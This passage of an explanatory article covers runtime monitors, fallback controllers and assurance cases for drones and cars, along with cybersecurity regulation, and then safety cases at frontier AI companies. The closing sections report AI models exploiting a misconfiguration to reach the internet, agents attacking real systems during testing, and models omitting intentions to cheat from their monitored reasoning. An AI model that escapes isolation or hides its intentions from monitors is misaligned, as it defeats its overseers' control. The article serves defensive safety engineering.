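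### What a monitor cannot detect

A monitor can check only the sensor readings. Suppose the attacker adds a constant 10 m to the obstacle's apparent distance, starting when the lidar first detects it. The readings then contain no jump or drift, so even the monitor with a history accepts them. An attacker who hides the obstacle completely leaves no reading to check. The theorems in the 2018 paper assume that sensor errors stay within a known limit, and Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion to ensure this. The car therefore needs a second sensor that the attacker cannot falsify in the same way.

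Monitors of this kind are also poorly suited to checking confidentiality. Checking noninterference requires comparing two runs with different secrets, but a monitor observes only the run that happens. A drone that leaks its key through the timing of its replies may pass every check on its position, speed and commands. The company can monitor some of the conditions for confidentiality, such as whether device interrupts are still disabled, but it has to look for the leaks themselves by running experiments in which it changes the secret.

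### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller operates the machine while a monitor checks it, and a simpler, verified controller takes over after an alarm. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex monitors serve the same purpose, but they come with a proof of their own correctness and check physical behaviour as well as the controller's decisions.

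A bad command is easier to correct than a physical deviation because the software can check the command before it reaches the motors and replace it with a safe one. A deviation shows up only in later measurements, after it has changed the car's position or speed. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback controller preserves safety if it acts from the start of the deviation, but a real car can respond only after measuring the deviation.

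ModelPlex therefore includes a prediction monitor, which tests whether the car would stay safe until the next check even if its movement deviated from the model by a stated maximum. If it might not, the simple controller takes over while there is still room to stop. No monitor can ensure this without a limit on the deviation. If the model assumes braking of at least 5 m/s² but the wet road permits only 3 m/s², the simple controller may take over too late.

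The simple controller must also work without relying on whatever caused the alarm. If false GPS signals trigger a drone's fallback and the fallback is to fly home by GPS, the attacker can still steer the drone. Landing with a camera and a height sensor would avoid relying on GPS, provided there is somewhere safe to land. The monitor, the switch and the simple controller belong to the trusted computing base, so the main software must not be able to change or delay them. Isolation like that provided by seL4 on the HACMS helicopter would help prevent this.

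An attacker who cannot cause a crash may still trigger the alarm. One false reading could make a car stop on a motorway or a delivery drone land where a thief is waiting. Even if false alarms are rare in ordinary use, an attacker can cause one whenever the car passes.

A graded response can make such attacks less damaging. The car could first slow down, which lets it tolerate a larger error, then compare its other sensors, and stop only if the disagreement continues. Waiting for several bad readings also reduces false alarms, but the car travels 2 m for every reading it waits. A wider tolerance has a similar drawback because it leaves more room for drift. So that designers don't protect safety by giving up availability, the guarantee should state how often the fallback may operate and what service remains when it does.

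### Assurance cases and recorded doubts

An operator needs a record of which guarantee depends on which monitor. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An assurance case makes the same kind of argument for any important claim, including security. It divides the claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence and assumptions. *Assured Autonomy* says that such an argument is useful only in its intended context, including the threat model, and should explain how sensitive the result is to changes in that context.

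In an assurance case, a defeater is a recorded reason for doubting the argument. For the drone's geo-fence, one defeater might be that the tracking camera used to measure GPS errors was badly calibrated, which would weaken the evidence. Another might be that the measurements are sound but come from flights during which nobody transmitted false signals.

The company can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the drone, or narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies. If it accepts the remaining risk, it should record who decided this and why. The people who write the case usually want the drone approved, so they have little reason to look for doubts. The company should let people who gain nothing from approval add defeaters, and should record every successful red-team attack as a defeater.

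An entry for a delivery drone might look like this, with invented figures:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The drone stays inside its permitted area. It starts to stop 25 m before the edge, which allows 10 m for position error and 15 m for stopping. |
| Model version | Flight model 3.2, for software release 5.1 and the current GPS receiver |
| Assumption | The GPS position is within 10 m of the true position. |
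| Evidence | 3,000 ordinary test flights with no larger error, and 40 flights on which a red team transmitted false signals and the monitor detected them before the error reached 10 m |
| Monitor | Ten times a second, software compares the movement reported by GPS with the movement measured by a downward-facing camera, both since the last check and over the whole flight. |
| Response | Stop using GPS, land with the camera and height sensor, and alert the operator. |
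| Defeater | Over open water the camera cannot measure movement reliably, so a slow drift could go unnoticed. |
| Decision | The drone does not fly over open water. The head of flight safety reviews this before approving any new route. |

The entry includes instructions for the operator to follow when the assumption fails. Without them, the operator would have only a few seconds after an alarm to work out whether the geo-fence still works.

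### When to reopen the guarantee

Some changes make it necessary to review the case even if no monitor has raised an alarm:

- **New hardware.** A different processor may have hidden state that the kernel does not clear, and a different GPS receiver may have larger errors or recover more slowly from jamming.
- **A software update.** The proof covers a particular version of the code. An update to unverified code can also matter if that code supplies data to the geo-fence or shares memory with it.
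- **A new place of use.** A drone tested over farmland may encounter GPS interference near a border, or reflections from tall buildings. In the sample entry, the first route across a lake would remove the reason for accepting the defeater.
- **A published attack.** An attack on another company's product may use an ability that the drone's attacker model leaves out. A new AI model that makes known attacks much cheaper can have the same effect.

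Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revision. If an operator widens the tolerance to stop the resulting alarms, that changes the model, so the engineers have to repeat the proof with the wider tolerance.

When a company reopens a guarantee, it may need to recheck only the claims that depend on the changed part, which it can find in the record. If it replaces the GPS receiver, the argument about authenticated commands probably still holds, but the geo-fence needs new measurements. Until those are ready, the company can ground the drones, restrict them to places where the old margin is clearly sufficient, or accept the risk temporarily. A temporary exception needs an end date because it otherwise tends to become permanent.

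### What regulators and AI companies require

UN Regulation 155 already requires vehicle manufacturers to continue this work after a vehicle is on the road. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cybersecurity, monitor for attacks and vulnerabilities, and assess whether their defences still work against new threats. They must report the results to the approval authority at least once a year and notify it of changes to the vehicle type that affect cybersecurity. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite-navigation messages.

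The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other products with software that connect to a device or network. It excludes vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules and products certified under its aviation-safety law, so a drone company has to check which rules apply to its aircraft. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026, with an early warning within 24 hours. Most other obligations apply from 11 December 2027, including a documented risk assessment that the manufacturer keeps up to date and security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. A modification that affects compliance or changes the product's intended purpose can require a new assessment.

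Neither law requires a formal proof. A company could comply with both and still have no list of the assumptions behind a theorem it advertises. But the duties to monitor attacks and reassess risks give it a legal reason to employ someone to maintain one.

Companies that train advanced AI models have begun to use similar arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy. Covering development matters because the agents in the 2026 incidents attacked real systems while still being tested.

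OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows less about a model's behaviour, and more on alignment and system-level controls after deployment. The company says the Hugging Face incident showed why isolation alone is not enough, and it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

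OpenAI also changed the system that its guarantee describes. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), an OpenAI model exploited a wrong setting and reached the internet on 20 September, and the company then suspended training for the rest of the month. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. InfoCom reports that such exercises had exposed a series of weaknesses before OpenAI adopted the policy.

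"No model can reach the live internet during training" is a good claim for a safety case, because engineers can inspect the connections, monitor outgoing traffic and stop a run if anything gets through. A claim that the model is aligned is much harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and the company acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves an intention to cheat out of its reasoning. As with a false sensor, the monitor depends on information from the part that may be at fault.

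The evidence that the new process works comes mainly from OpenAI. It says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, both internal bodies. Maintaining the isolation will also be difficult because thousands of researchers build and modify the training environments, as an OpenAI security engineer explained in September. Each modification could reopen the safety case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether the security benefit of disconnecting data centres would justify the burden for a company acting alone, since research teams might have to work inside them.
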